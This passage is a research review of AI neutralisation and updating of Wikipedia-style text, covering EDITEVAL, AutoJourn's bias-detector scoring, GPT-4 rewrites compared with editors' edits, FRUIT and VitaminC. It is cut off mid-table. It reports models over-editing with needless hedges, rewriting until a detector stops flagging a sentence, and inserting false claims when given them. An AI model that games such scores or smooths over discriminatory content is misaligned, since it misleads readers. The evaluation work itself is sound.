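*EDITEVAL* uses ordinary instructions to test models on seven editing tasks. The neutralisation task uses 1,000 sentences from the WNC, and the updating task uses two datasets, FRUIT and WAFER-INSERT. FRUIT supplies a Wikipedia passage and newer evidence from other articles. For WAFER-INSERT, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues deleted a sentence from a passage, and the model had to write it back using the supplied sources. The passage need not contain anything outdated, so WAFER-INSERT tests whether a model can add missing information.

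Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues released the first version in September 2022, and the models they tested are long out of date. The first number in the table is SARI. The second is exact match for neutralisation and Update-ROUGE for updating. Update-ROUGE measures word overlap with the reference in the updated sentences only.

| Model | Neutralisation (WNC) | Updating (FRUIT) | Updating (WAFER-INSERT) |
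|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the original | 31.9 / 0.0 | 29.8 / 0.0 | 33.6 / – |
| Tk-Instruct | 31.3 / 0.4 | 12.6 / 3.6 | 1.3 / 4.5 |
| T0 | 22.3 / 0.0 | 14.2 / 9.6 | 5.1 / 16.3 |
| T0++ | 29.3 / 0.3 | 12.6 / 3.7 | 4.4 / 8.1 |
| OPT | 31.2 / 0.4 | 35.9 / 27.3 | 26.7 / 11.2 |
| GPT-3 | 31.7 / 0.6 | 36.0 / 21.5 | 27.2 / 10.6 |
| InstructGPT | 35.4 / 2.2 | 36.3 / 24.7 | 23.6 / 16.1 |
| PEER (3 billion parameters) | 53.3 / 21.6 | 39.1 / 30.9 | 34.4 / 18.7 |
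| PEER (11 billion parameters) | 54.5 / 22.8 | 39.6 / 31.4 | 34.9 / 20.4 |
| Trained specialist | – / 45.8 | – / 47.4 | – / – |

InstructGPT was the only general-purpose model to beat copying on neutralisation. None of them beat it on WAFER-INSERT, where even PEER barely did.

The wording of the request also affected the scores, which are averages over nine neutralisation instructions such as "Remove POV" and "Make this text less biased". The larger PEER model matched the reference 30.9% of the time with the best instruction and 15.7% with the worst.

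Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues concluded that models lagged furthest behind specialists on neutralisation and updating. The best model scored 50% below the specialist on neutralisation (22.8 against 45.8) and 34% below on FRUIT, an updating benchmark (31.4 against 47.4). They reported gaps of 5–14% on other tasks, but their scores give a gap of about 17% for making text clearer, and the best models beat the specialist scores listed for simplification. The gaps on neutralisation and updating are still the largest when calculated from those scores.

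The size of the neutralisation gap is less certain because it depends on the measure. The 50% figure is based on exact match, while most of the others are based on scores that give partial credit. The larger PEER model is 56% behind the largest *CoEdIT* model, a later specialist, on exact match, but only 23% behind on SARI, a partial-credit score (54.5 against 71.0). Neutralisation still looks like a weak point, but by a smaller margin.

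InstructGPT's exact match of 2.2% means that 22 in every 1,000 of its edits were identical to the editor's. The other edits were not necessarily failures. The original ChatGPT model did even worse in the tests reported in *CoEdIT*, with an exact match of 0.1% and a SARI of 28.5, below the score for copying the text unchanged. Copying earns nothing for additions or deletions, so ChatGPT could score lower only by changing words that the Wikipedia editors had kept. This suggests over-editing, but removing a second biased word that the editor had missed would lower the score in the same way as needless paraphrase.

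PEER's results show the same problem. When Schick and colleagues ran a version of PEER for three passes, feeding its output back in after each of the first two, its exact match on neutralisation fell from 32.7% to 12.4%, though its SARI on FRUIT improved slightly. Extra passes suit the neutralisation test poorly because the right answer changes only one word.

SARI can also stay high when a model fails to do what the user asked. *CoEdIT* trained one model on examples with shuffled instructions, so a neutralisation pair might come with a request to fix the grammar. Exact match on neutralisation fell from 48.8% to 25.4%, but SARI fell only from 70.4 to 69.2.

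Still, a specialist editing model that does well on these scores can also please human readers. Language experts compared *CoEdIT*'s edits of 50 texts with those of GPT3-Edit, a much larger OpenAI editing model. They preferred *CoEdIT*'s edits for 64% of the texts and GPT3-Edit's for 10%. The experts judged fluency, accuracy and preservation of meaning across several kinds of edit, so the result is only indirect evidence about neutrality.

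### Scoring edits with a bias detector

A bias detector needs no reference edit, so it doesn't penalise a good edit for using different words. *AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) describes a system that turns social media discussions into news articles and then neutralises them. A detector gives each sentence a probability of being biased. A model trained on the WNC rewrites the flagged sentences, and a GPT model tries again if the first rewrite is not neutral enough.

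Ghosh and colleagues define "bias reduction" as the relative fall in the detector's probability. A fall from 0.80 to 0.07, for example, would be a reduction of about 91%. The WNC-trained model achieved 84.7% alone and 91.5% when combined with GPT.

The probability expresses the detector's confidence that a sentence is biased, not how biased the sentence is, so this result does not mean that the combination removed 91.5% of the bias. The detector can also be wrong about both versions of a sentence. In one of *AutoJourn*'s sample reports, it gave a probability of 0.67 to a sentence saying that US–China relations would require "a careful blend of diplomacy, economic foresight, and adaptive strategies". The system deleted "careful", which presumably lowered the score, but it is hard to see what bias this removed.

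A detector may also depend on particular words. In *The "10th Juror"*, Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on Dutch government documents after replacing some biased terms with less familiar ones. The sentences were meant to be as biased as before, but the performance of two detectors fell by 32% and 38%. If a detector has learned that "reckless" signals bias but has rarely seen "harebrained", swapping one for the other could lower the bias score without removing the insult. *AutoJourn*'s detector is similar, although nobody has shown that it has this weakness to the same degree. Miao and colleagues' own multi-agent detector lost only 2–4%, so better detectors can reduce the problem.

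A detector given only one sentence would miss some kinds of bias, even if it interpreted every word correctly. For example, "The closure of Mill Street caused three shops to shut" is biased if most sources reject that claim, but the detector could not detect this without the sources.

The score is even less informative when the same detector helps choose the edit. If a system keeps rewriting a sentence until the detector stops flagging it, the final score will be good whether the rewrites removed the bias or only found biased wording that the detector misses. Miao and colleagues count a rewrite as successful when their own detector no longer flags it, and the best version of their system succeeded on 95% of the biased sentences it had correctly identified. This check is useful for catching failed rewrites, but the 95% is not independent evidence that the other rewrites removed the bias.

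Detector-based evaluations usually also check that the edit preserved the meaning. *AutoJourn* reports a BLEU score of about 0.93, which measures word overlap with the reference edit. But on Pryzant and colleagues' test, copying the biased sentence unchanged scored 0.91. Miao and colleagues found in early trials that broad rewrites often improved the tone but changed who did what. They told their system to make only minimal changes. They also warn that a tool like theirs could make a discriminatory policy sound acceptable without changing the policy.

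### When two measures disagree

Islam (2026), in *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, tested whether editing could reduce differences in how messages address different audiences, and whether edits that improve one measure of bias also improve another. Language models had written the messages, which were about climate change, for particular audiences. The messages were paired so that only the audience's gender (660 pairs) or age group (1,980 pairs) differed.

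One measure was a formula that scores each message for words expressing agency, certainty and commands. Islam used three methods to bring the two scores in each pair closer together: substituting words by rule, rewriting with a language model, and keeping only the rewrites that passed certain checks. All three narrowed the gap. Word substitution, for instance, reduced the average gap in the gender pairs from 0.73 to 0.31.

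Two other language models that had not written or chosen the edits then rated how much the messages in each pair differed in assertiveness, certainty, directive force and warmth. By their ratings, all three methods increased the differences by 0.03 to 0.10 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The formula does not cover warmth, so an edit could change how friendly a message sounded without affecting the score the edit was meant to improve.

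Choosing edits by a score can also help. In another experiment, a language model chose edits using ratings much like those the independent evaluators gave. Those edits reduced the differences in three of four comparisons under one evaluator and in all four under the other. The average improvement was small, about 0.02 points.

The study compares pairs of messages, so it does not test whether a single article has become more neutral. Its evaluators' absolute ratings are also unreliable. Depending on the question, they gave the same rating between 25% and 69% of the time, and their scores correlated only weakly with those of the one human annotator. But whether or not either evaluator is right, if two reasonable measures can move in opposite directions after the same edit, an improvement on the one that guided the edit is weak evidence of less bias. *AutoJourn*'s 91.5% would be more convincing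 if a second detector, or readers who did not know which version was the original, agreed that the rewritten sentences were more neutral.

Checks on wording did not guarantee that rewrites kept the original meaning either. Islam accepted only rewrites that overlapped heavily with the original and were of similar length. One rewrite that met these requirements changed both the age group the message addressed and one of its main recommendations.

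## GPT-4 compared with Wikipedia editors

In *Seeing Like an AI*, first posted in 2024 and published in its final form in May 2026, Ashkinaze and colleagues found that language models were bad at recognising biased sentences. They also had GPT-4 rewrite biased sentences, then compared its versions word for word with those of Wikipedia editors and asked members of the public for their opinions. GPT-4 usually removed the words that the editors had removed, but it also changed a lot that they had left alone. Members of the public still preferred its versions to the editors'.

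### Recognising a biased sentence

The recognition test used 300 sentences from the WNC. Half were biased and half were editors' neutral rewrites, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium with three prompts that defined neutrality differently. One relied on what the models had already learned about bias, another listed the five NPOV principles, and the third covered only the kinds of biased wording found in the corpus. They ran each prompt with and without ten labelled examples. The 18 combinations of model, prompt and examples produced 5,358 usable labels.

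Accuracy averaged 58% overall, 61% for GPT-4 and 55% for ChatGPT 3.5. The choice of definition did not make a statistically significant difference for any model. The researchers also tried step-by-step reasoning, prompts that GPT-4 had refined by itself, and asking for the type of bias first. The best of these reached 64%, but on only 90 sentences, and the result was not statistically distinguishable from the 63% GPT-4 scored with the plain policy text.

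Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 labeled too many sentences biased (83% of them), while Mistral-Medium labeled too many neutral. GPT-4 made both errors about equally often. All three models received the same sentences and prompts, so two people who ask different models to check the same article could get opposite advice.

The models scored low partly because they sometimes mistook an attributed opinion for the article's own claim. One neutral sentence reported that an advertisement had called Obama a "hypocrite" over armed guards in schools. GPT-4 flagged it for stating an opinion as a fact, although the sentence attributed the opinion to the advertisement, as NPOV recommends. Mistral-Medium made the same mistake with a sentence about Iran's rulers denouncing neckties as decadent. The models relied heavily on loaded words. They did well on sentences with words like "brilliant" and "excellent",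 and badly on biased sentences without such words. A model like this would flag "a reckless plan" in the article about Nora Pell, but might also flag "the opposition leader called the plan reckless".

Some of the errors probably come from the test itself. For example, models tended to miss a supposedly biased sentence saying that "they" can see far across Illinois and Lake Michigan on a clear day. It is hard to see what is wrong with it without the rest of the article. Ashkinaze and colleagues estimated that known labelling errors in the corpus changed the average accuracy by less than one percentage point, but that estimate doesn't cover missing context. They also didn't ask a panel of Wikipedia editors to label the same sentences, so we don't know what a good score would be.

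All three models are now old. Ahamed, Wang and Matthews (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Bias Detection on Wikipedia*, ran a similar test with three Claude models and 400 sentences from the same corpus. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of these Claude models, had the best result, 69.0%, when the prompt included the NPOV principles with explanations. When the prompt only asked whether a sentence was biased or neutral, it scored 51.75%, because it called 378 of the 400 sentences neutral.

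Ahamed and colleagues conclude that the prompt matters more than the model. But their policy prompts also included an instruction to count even slight violations as biased, which the bare prompt lacked. That instruction alone could have made Sonnet 4.5 less reluctant to call text biased. Ashkinaze and colleagues included a similar instruction in all three of their definitions, which may be why adding the policy made so little difference in their test.

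The rise from 63% to 69% is weak evidence of progress. With 400 sentences, the margin of error is between four and five percentage points. The Clarkson team also took its neutral sentences from a separate part of the corpus, while Ashkinaze and colleagues used editors' rewrites, which can differ from the biased versions by a single word. Sonnet 4.5 dates from September 2025, so the result does not show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

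Models do better when the slant is larger. In *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025), models read three versions of an article with different ideological framings and had to pick the one human annotators considered most neutral. They were right 68% to 85% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A whole article offers more clues than a sentence, and comparing versions is easier than judging one alone. Still, the same models often chose slanted articles when the researchers tested their preferences, so a model that can recognise neutral text may not favour it.

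*Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) considers detectors trained on editors' past decisions a good fit for judging the tone of Wikipedia articles, but urges caution about assuming that general-purpose language models can evaluate neutrality.

### What GPT-4 changed

Ashkinaze and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rewrite 200 biased sentences that Wikipedia editors had corrected. Because people had already flagged the sentences as biased, the model only had to repair them. Two prompts asked directly for a neutral version. The other two used a method based on constitutional AI, in which a model criticises a text according to written rules and then revises it. One prompt of each type also told the model to change as few words as possible. The four prompts produced 800 rewrites.

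On average, GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia editors removed (recall), but the editors removed only 37% of the words that GPT-4 removed (precision). Not counting very common words, GPT-4 added or removed 13.9 words per sentence, compared with 3.8 for the editors.

One of the sentences began "Unfortunately, this language is rarely used by residents of Java" and went on to explain, in faulty English, that they "think out of date". The only word the editor removed was "unfortunately". GPT-4's direct rewrite dropped that word too, but also changed the explanation to "possibly because it is perceived as out of date". Leaving out common words, it removed "unfortunately", "especially" and "think". One of those three matches the editor's single removal, so

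precision = 1/3 = 33% and recall = 1/1 = 100%

The critique method produced a sentence calling the language "less commonly used", "reflecting changes in linguistic preferences". This version removed "unfortunately", "rarely", "especially", "think" and "date", so its recall is also 100%, but its precision is 20% (1/5).

Some of the extra changes matter more than others. Replacing "they think" with "it is perceived as" repairs the grammar. "Possibly" makes the explanation less certain, and "less commonly" is a weaker claim than "rarely". The critique version also replaces the speakers' reason for abandoning the language with a vague phrase. These removals all count equally toward precision.

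A rewrite can also get a perfect score without making the sentence more neutral. A caption described Mathew Brady as a "noted photographer", and the editor deleted "noted". GPT-4's critique version deleted it too, but added that Brady was "widely recognized for his contributions to photography". Precision and recall are both 100% because they count only removals, yet the new phrase praises Brady at least as much as "noted" did.

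The four prompts gave quite different results:

| Prompt | Precision | Recall | Words added | Words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique, then revise | 29% | 89% | 17.5 | 8.4 |
| Critique, then revise, changing little | 36% | 82% | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Direct request | 37% | 77% | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Direct request, changing little | 47% | 67% | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Wikipedia editors | – | – | 1.4 | 2.4 |

When the direct request included the instruction to change little, GPT-4's precision rose by ten percentage points and its recall fell by ten. It made fewer needless changes but also missed more of the words that the editors had removed. Even then, on average, more than half of the words it removed were ones that the editor had kept. A reviewer who must approve every change may prefer high precision, while someone who wants to find every problem may prefer high recall.

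Ashkinaze and colleagues also report that GPT-4 mostly added words while the editors mostly deleted them. GPT-4 did average more additions (8.0) than removals (5.8) per rewrite, but most of the difference comes from the critique method when it was used without the instruction to change little. With the direct request, GPT-4 removed slightly more than it added. With every prompt, it still added more words for each one it removed than the editors did.

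GPT-4 may have a general tendency to add rather than remove. Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, gave people, GPT-4 and GPT-4o a spatial task and a writing task that could be completed by adding or removing. People tended to add, and the models had a stronger tendency to do so. When removing was more efficient, people added less often, but GPT-4 added more often. In the writing task, both models added more when the instruction used a positive verb, so a request to "improve" a text may lead to more additions than a request to "edit" it. Critiques may have a similar effect because they give the model a paragraph of complaints to answer.

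Most of what GPT-4 added was unnecessary. Two of the researchers read 48 rewrites and found unnecessary additions in 14 of them, usually hedges or needless attempts to cover both sides. In a sentence about a software feature, for example, GPT-4 added that support "can vary" and that readers should check the documentation. The researchers found no invented facts. The closest case was a rewrite that described evolution as widely accepted among scientists, which is true but was not in the original, so a reviewer would have to check it.

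Examples can make a model more restrained. Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026), in *TSM-Bench*, tested prompts for neutralising Wikipedia text with GPT-4o mini. For English sentences, a prompt with the NPOV policy and five examples scored 0.55 for word overlap with the editor's version (BLEU), compared with 0.34 for a minimal prompt. But a classifier trained to recognise neutral style classified 91% of the rewrites from the longer prompt as neutral, and about 90% from the minimal one. The examples brought the wording closer to the editors' without making it noticeably more neutral by this measure. Similarly, much of the difference between GPT-4's edits and the reference edits came from changes that had little to do with bias.

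### Why readers preferred GPT-4's edits

Ashkinaze and colleagues then asked 147 people in the United States to compare the rewrites. After a short training exercise on neutral language, each participant saw ten biased sentences, each followed by the editor's version and one of GPT-4's. The two versions appeared in random order with the changes marked, and participants did not know which was which. The study used 44 sentences in all, and included only GPT-4 rewrites from the prompts that asked for few changes.

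Participants chose GPT-4's version as more neutral 70% of the time when it came from the direct request and 69% when it came from the critique method. The researchers worried that people who saw no real difference might have had to choose one anyway, so they ran a pilot study in which 20 others could answer "no substantial difference". These participants gave that answer in 21% of cases but still preferred GPT-4. For the direct request, they chose its version 56% of the time and the editor's 15%.

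Careless reading probably doesn't explain the preference for GPT-4's version, because participants who had answered all three training questions correctly preferred it even more often, about 75% of the time.

GPT-4's versions may have seemed more neutral partly because they were better written. GPT-4 fixed the grammar of the Java sentence and the editor did not, and a well-written sentence may seem more neutral than a clumsy one. Participants chose GPT-4's version as more fluent 65% of the time for the direct request and 57% for the critique method. But if fluency were the main reason for the neutrality ratings, the critique method should also have had a much smaller lead in neutrality than the direct request, and its lead was almost as large. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the two methods also differed in how much they changed. A better check would be to look only at pairs where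 a participant found the editor's version more fluent, and see which version that person considered more neutral.

Another possibility is that the editors' versions were not very good. Some leave obvious problems behind. In a sentence about a wrestler, for example, the editor deleted "awesome" but kept "gimmick", which GPT-4 removed. (In wrestling, "gimmick" is also an ordinary term for a performer's persona, so the editor may have kept it on purpose.)

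In one case the editor arguably made the sentence worse. The original said a clinic offering herbal medicine and acupuncture "can treat" many health conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", which implies more strongly that the treatments work. GPT-4's direct version said the clinic "provides services for" these conditions, and its critique version said it "claims to treat" them. Neither asserts that the treatments work. A score based on the editor's version would still favour a model that wrote "treats".

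"Claims to treat" is also debatable, because under NPOV editors should be careful with the word "claim". The Clarkson researchers' prompt with examples listed "claims to cure cancer" as a violation and suggested "is used to treat cancer" instead. Some doubt is appropriate if reliable medical sources doubt the clinic's treatments, but an editor can't tell from the sentence alone whether they do. "Provides services for" avoids the problem but gives the reader less information.

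*LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias*, a review by Bayer and Bri in Wikipedia's community newspaper, suggests that editors may also limit their changes to other people's writing to stay on good terms with them, even when a bolder edit would be more neutral. A reader who sees only a single sentence has no reason to value that restraint.

Finally, the public may want something different from what Wikipedia's policy requires. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings has taught models to write in a way that people in general like. But Wikipedia editors interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) said that model-written text often breaks NPOV because its tone is too positive or promotional. Their complaint covers model-written text in general, including new text, so it may apply less to rewrites of biased sentences. A casual reader might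 also find a needless hedge fair-minded, while an editor could see it as presenting a fact as an opinion.

The best way to separate the last two explanations would be to show the same pairs to experienced Wikipedia editors without saying who wrote which. If they also preferred GPT-4's versions, the original edits were probably weak; if they preferred the editors', the two groups have different standards. Ashkinaze and colleagues considered a large sample of Wikipedians ideal but too difficult to assemble. The clinic example shows that weak reference edits explain at least some of the preference, but how much is unclear.

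### Do neutralised texts affect readers differently?

Readers rarely see an original and its rewrite side by side, so an edit that looks better in a direct comparison might make no difference to someone who reads only one version.

In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) used OpenAI's o3-mini to replace emotional words with milder ones in ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning American broadcaster. When 100 conservatives saw both versions together, they rated the softened headlines slightly less biased than the originals (59.4 versus 63.1 on a scale of 0 to 100). In the main trial, 176 Republicans saw only one version of each headline. The softening had no significant effect on how biased, trustworthy or complete they found a headline, or on how open they were to its perspective.

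One of the edits suggests why. The original headline called Donald Trump's "attack" on the Civil Rights Act "a license to discriminate", and the edit replaced "attack" with "criticism" and "license" with "permission". The softened version makes the same accusation, and "criticism" describes an executive order less accurately than "attack" does.

In a second trial, o3-mini could restructure the headlines. It changed the accusation to say the policy was "viewed as" permitting discrimination. This time, the 176 conservative participants rated the new versions as less biased (by 0.34 points on a seven-point scale) and more trustworthy (by 0.37 points). The 172 liberal participants also trusted them slightly more (by 0.16 points), so the edits did not alienate the outlet's usual audience. Across both groups, readers were slightly more willing to consider the article's perspective.

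These edits were not neutralisations by Wikipedia's standard. The prompt asked for a "conservative communication style", so some of the improvement may have come from writing in a style that one group of readers likes. The edits may also have changed the facts. Other conservatives compared each pair of headlines, and in 38% of their judgements they said the rewrite had added, removed or changed a factual claim. The figure was 24% for the simple word replacements.

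Feroz and Kunst also asked language models to predict the results by answering as simulated participants with the same ages, politics and other characteristics as the real ones. For the first trial, all six models predicted significant improvements on every measure, although the real readers showed none. In the second trial, the simulated conservatives again responded more strongly than the real ones. A developer who tested edits only on simulated readers would therefore have approved the word replacements from the first trial.

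This is a reason to be cautious about using models to grade neutralised text. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) asks a language model whether each rewrite fixed a particular NPOV violation. This allows for different good answers, but the test automatically fails any rewrite that is more than 98% similar to the original, so that a model can't pass by copying. In a long sentence, that rule could also fail an edit that correctly deletes one short word. Model graders can also be consistent without being right. When *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reworded its instructions for judging neutrality, 86% of the models' ratings stayed exactly the same, but the models could have repeated the same mistakes.

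Trust and openness are also different from beliefs, since readers might trust a rewritten article more and still keep the same opinion of its subject. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) measured opinions in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. Their 1,912 participants read summaries of two events in American history, a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968, and then answered questions about related political issues. Some summaries came from Wikipedia and others from GPT-4o. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), people who read GPT-4o's ordinary summaries averaged 3.57, compared with 3.47 for those who read Wikipedia's.

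The difference is small, but GPT-4o had not been told to favour either side, and its summaries were factually accurate. Two accurate texts can thus affect opinion differently. The result does not show which text was more neutral, since the Wikipedia summaries may have had a slant of their own. GPT-4o also wrote its summaries from scratch, and changing a few words of an existing text would probably have a smaller effect.

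No published trial seems to have tested whether a model's neutralising edit changes what readers believe about the subject. Researchers could give each participant the original article about Mill Street, a Wikipedia editor's version or a model's version, and then ask why the three shops closed.

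## Updating a text from supplied evidence: FRUIT and VitaminC

Logan and colleagues introduced the FRUIT test ("faithfully reflecting updated information in text") in 2021. A model gets an old Wikipedia passage and newer evidence about its subject, and has to write the updated passage. FRUIT is one of the two updating datasets in *EDITEVAL*, where general-purpose models scored well below a trained specialist model.

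One example is an article about Tom Kristensson, a Swedish rally driver. Newer text elsewhere in Wikipedia showed that he had moved to a different competition and gave his results for 2019 and 2020. The updated article names the new competition in its first sentence and adds two sentences about the results. It leaves out the number of rounds he won, although that was in the evidence. A model therefore has to work out which parts of the old article the evidence contradicts and which new facts are worth adding. About 80% of the updates in the dataset require ignoring some of the evidence.

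### Building the test from Wikipedia snapshots

Logan and colleagues compared saved copies of English Wikipedia, using those from November 2019 and November 2020 for the training data and those from November 2020 and June 2021 for the test. The earlier version of an article's introduction was the old text, and the later version was the reference edit. The evidence was new sentences, table rows and list entries in other articles that mentioned the same subject.

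Many Wikipedia edits only change the style, so the researchers kept an article only if its new introduction mentioned a person, place or other named thing that the old one did not. This filter would also reject an article whose only change was a new population figure, so it probably removed some real updates.

FRUIT matches evidence to changes by assuming that a piece of evidence supports an updated sentence if both mention the same newly added name. By that rule, only about a third of the updates had any support. Some of the rest were superficial, but others added claims that the evidence did not support, and a model trained on those can learn to invent things. For a cleaner test, nine annotators spent about 500 hours removing unsupported claims from 914 of the updated articles.

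### Scoring an update

An unchanged copy of the old article scored 0 on UpdateROUGE but 78.1 on ordinary ROUGE, which measures word overlap across the whole text. The best updating system in the comparison had about the same ordinary ROUGE score.

UpdateROUGE still treats all words alike. If the reference is "Pell became mayor in May 2026" and a model writes "Pell became mayor in June 2026", five of the six words match, for a single-word score of 83%. Logan and colleagues therefore added three measures based on entities, meaning the names and similar items that a program picks out of the text:

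- Unsupported entity words are those that appear in the model's update but in neither the old article nor the evidence.
- Entity precision is the share of entity words in the model's update that also appear in the reference's entities.
- Entity recall is the share of the reference's entity words that the model's update includes.

Logan and colleagues warn that these measures can overstate how faithful an update is, because a model can name the right entities but get the relation between them wrong. Suppose the evidence and the reference both say that Nora Pell succeeded Owen Marsh as mayor of Carrowby. The sentence "Owen Marsh succeeded Nora Pell as mayor of Carrowby" would have perfect entity precision and recall and no unsupported entity words, but it reverses the order of the mayors.

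### What T5 and EDIT5 got right and wrong

FRUIT tested T5, a Google model that turns one text into another, and its own variant of T5, called EDIT5. EDIT5 writes a number for each sentence it copies instead of writing out the whole article again. Before each new sentence, it lists the evidence it will use.

| System | UpdateROUGE (single words) | Entity precision | Entity recall | Unsupported entity words |
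|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the article | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Copy the article and all the evidence | 18.8 | 37.9 | 64.9 | 0.00 |
| T5-Large, no evidence | 31.1 | 52.7 | 44.9 | 2.67 |
| T5-Large with evidence | 44.3 | 62.2 | 50.7 | 2.34 |
| EDIT5-Large | 46.3 | 67.2 | 53.1 | 1.54 |
| EDIT5, 3 billion parameters | 47.4 | 69.9 | 52.5 | 1.58 |

Pasting all the evidence onto the end of the article gave the highest entity recall and no unsupported entity words, but the result reads badly. T5 scored 31.1 without seeing any evidence, probably in part because updated sentences keep much of their old wording. EDIT5's format helped a little at the same model size. Removing the step of listing evidence raised unsupported entity words from 1.54 to 1.89.

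Logan and colleagues then read 100 of the largest EDIT5 model's outputs. Half contained only supported claims, though 22 of those 50 left out something that was in the reference. Another 35 contained at least one unsupported claim, and 14 made no update at all. Of the 35 with unsupported claims, 21 had wrong numbers or dates, 14 had invented claims, and 11 distorted the evidence. Some had more than one of these faults.

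One output had two of the main problems. Holli Sullivan, a state legislator, became Indiana's secretary of state in March 2021, and a table in the evidence gave the exact date. EDIT5 added a sentence that dated her appointment to January 2020 and her predecessor's resignation announcement to February 2021, more than a year later. EDIT5 also didn't change the article's first sentence, which still described Sullivan as a member of the state legislature.

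EDIT5 could also use sparse evidence well. A list of deaths in March 2021 included the cinematographer Isidore Mankofsky under the 11th. From that entry, the model added the date of death to his article and changed "is an American cinematographer" to "was".

Some of the difficulty is in choosing what to change. When the researchers told EDIT5 which sentences to add, edit or delete and which evidence to use, entity recall rose from 53.1 to 64.5. But unsupported entity words also rose, from 1.54 to 2.42, so a model can still add unsupported details even when it is given the places to edit.

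These are 2021 models. A current model has probably read the updated articles in training, so its score on the same data would be hard to interpret. Logan and colleagues released their software so that others could build new tests from later copies of Wikipedia. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) instead compares what models write with and without the evidence. In the main condition, models get an old clinical recommendation and evidence from a revised guideline, and must write the new recommendation. In the others, they get only the old recommendation or neither document, which shows how much they could have produced from memory.

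### VitaminC's revision task

*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) presents VitaminC, a dataset built mainly to train fact-checking models. Its updating task is simpler than FRUIT's, where the model must choose what to use from a lot of evidence. In VitaminC, the model gets one outdated sentence and one short claim, and must change the sentence as little as possible so that it agrees with the claim.

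The dataset contains more than 100,000 Wikipedia revisions that changed a fact. For each one, annotators tried to write two opposite claims, one that the old sentence supports and the new one contradicts, and one the other way round. If *s* is the old sentence, *s′* the model's version and *c* the claim, the model succeeds when

*s* contradicts *c*, and *s′* supports *c*

A separate fact-checking model tests whether the second condition holds. The best system succeeded 76% of the time by this measure. Human raters also found that the system's sentences supported their claims at least as well as human-written ones did.

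Neither condition depends on whether the claim is true, so a model given a false claim succeeds if it inserts the claim and fails if it refuses. In one revision, an editor changed a sentence saying that spayed animals tend to gain weight into one that calls this a superstition. The annotators wrote a claim for each version. A model would succeed on one claim by making the editor's change and on the other by reversing it, although at most one of these edits could make the article more accurate.

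Some of the VitaminC data is false by design. Schuster and colleagues took false claims from FEVER, an earlier fact-checking dataset, and had annotators rewrite the Wikipedia sentences that refuted those claims so that they supported them instead. They did this because a fact-checker should judge a claim by the evidence it is given, and a model that has memorised the answer can ignore that evidence. When the evidence was reversed, a model trained only on FEVER changed its verdict in 56% of cases, and one also trained on VitaminC did so in 86%.

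An edit can also agree with a true claim and still contain errors. One claim said that the film *The House That Jack Built* had an approval rating above 45% from more than 13 critics. The old sentence gave 42% from 12 critics, with an average rating of 5.9 out of 10. The model changed it to 47% from 14 critics and kept the average. The new sentence agrees with the claim, but the claim contains neither new figure. The Wikipedia editor's version has 47%, 15 critics and an average of 6.3, so the model's percentage was right, its number of critics was wrong and its average was out of date.

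In another case, the claim was only that *The New York Times* had reviewed *Mad Max: Fury Road*. The old sentence quoted Lindsay Bahr of the Associated Press. The model kept her name and the quotation but changed her employer to the *Times*. The reference also credits the quotation to the *Times*, so even comparing the output with the reference would not have flagged the change.

Schuster and colleagues assume that an editor already knows the claim is true, so agreement with it is a reasonable goal. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) makes a similar choice explicit. It has models write sentences from facts that sometimes contradict common knowledge, and it instructs graders not to penalize implausibility. The 76% measures how often the model made the edit the claim required, so somebody still has to check whether the claim is true.

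### The two-step method that came before

The idea of rewriting a sentence to fit a claim goes back to *Automatic Fact-guided Sentence Modification* (Shah, Schuster and Barzilay, 2019). Shah et al. had no large collection of outdated sentences paired with new facts, so they split the task into two steps to train separately. One model masks the words that conflict with the claim, and a second uses the claim to fill the gaps. For example, given a sentence that a company considered "28 of their 42" shareholdings significant and a claim that the figure was 23 of 43, the system masks the old numbers and writes in the new ones.

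The masking model learns by minimising

loss = −log *p*(neutral) + (λ / *l*) × (number of words masked)

where *l* is the number of words in the sentence. "Neutral" has nothing to do with bias here. It means that the remaining words neither support nor contradict the claim, and *p* is a fact-checking model's estimate of the probability of that. The second term penalises masking, and λ sets the size of the penalty. At 0.5 the model masked nothing. At 0.4, the value that the researchers used, it masked about 26% of each sentence. Compared with masks that people had marked as the minimum necessary, its recall was 75% and its precision 27%. It usually found the conflicting words, but removed many others as well.

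The second model has to fill those extra gaps. One sentence described the film producer Albert S. Ruddy as Canadian-born and gave his date of birth as March 28, 1940. The claim was only that he was born in 1930. The system wrote that he was born on December 18, 1930, and was "Chinese-born". Shah and colleagues attribute this to the masking model deleting too much.

They also used the method to create training data for fact-checkers, rewriting 41,850 sentences that each contradicted a claim so that they supported it instead. People rated how well samples of the output agreed with the claims on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.00 for real updates and 3.98 for these rewrites, so the method inserted false claims about as successfully as true ones.

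### How one update can fail

Here is another invented passage about Carrowby:

> Mill Street closed to cars in 2021. It has 38 shops. The closure is a trial, and cars may return in 2026.

The evidence is a council report from June 2026. It says that the council has voted to make the closure permanent, and that a provisional count found 43 shops. A good update would be:

> Mill Street closed to cars in 2021, and in June 2026 the council voted to make the closure permanent. A provisional count that month found 43 shops.

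The table shows six ways for a model to get this wrong.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Unsupported detail | Writes that the council voted "unanimously" |
| Miscopied value | Writes "34 shops" |
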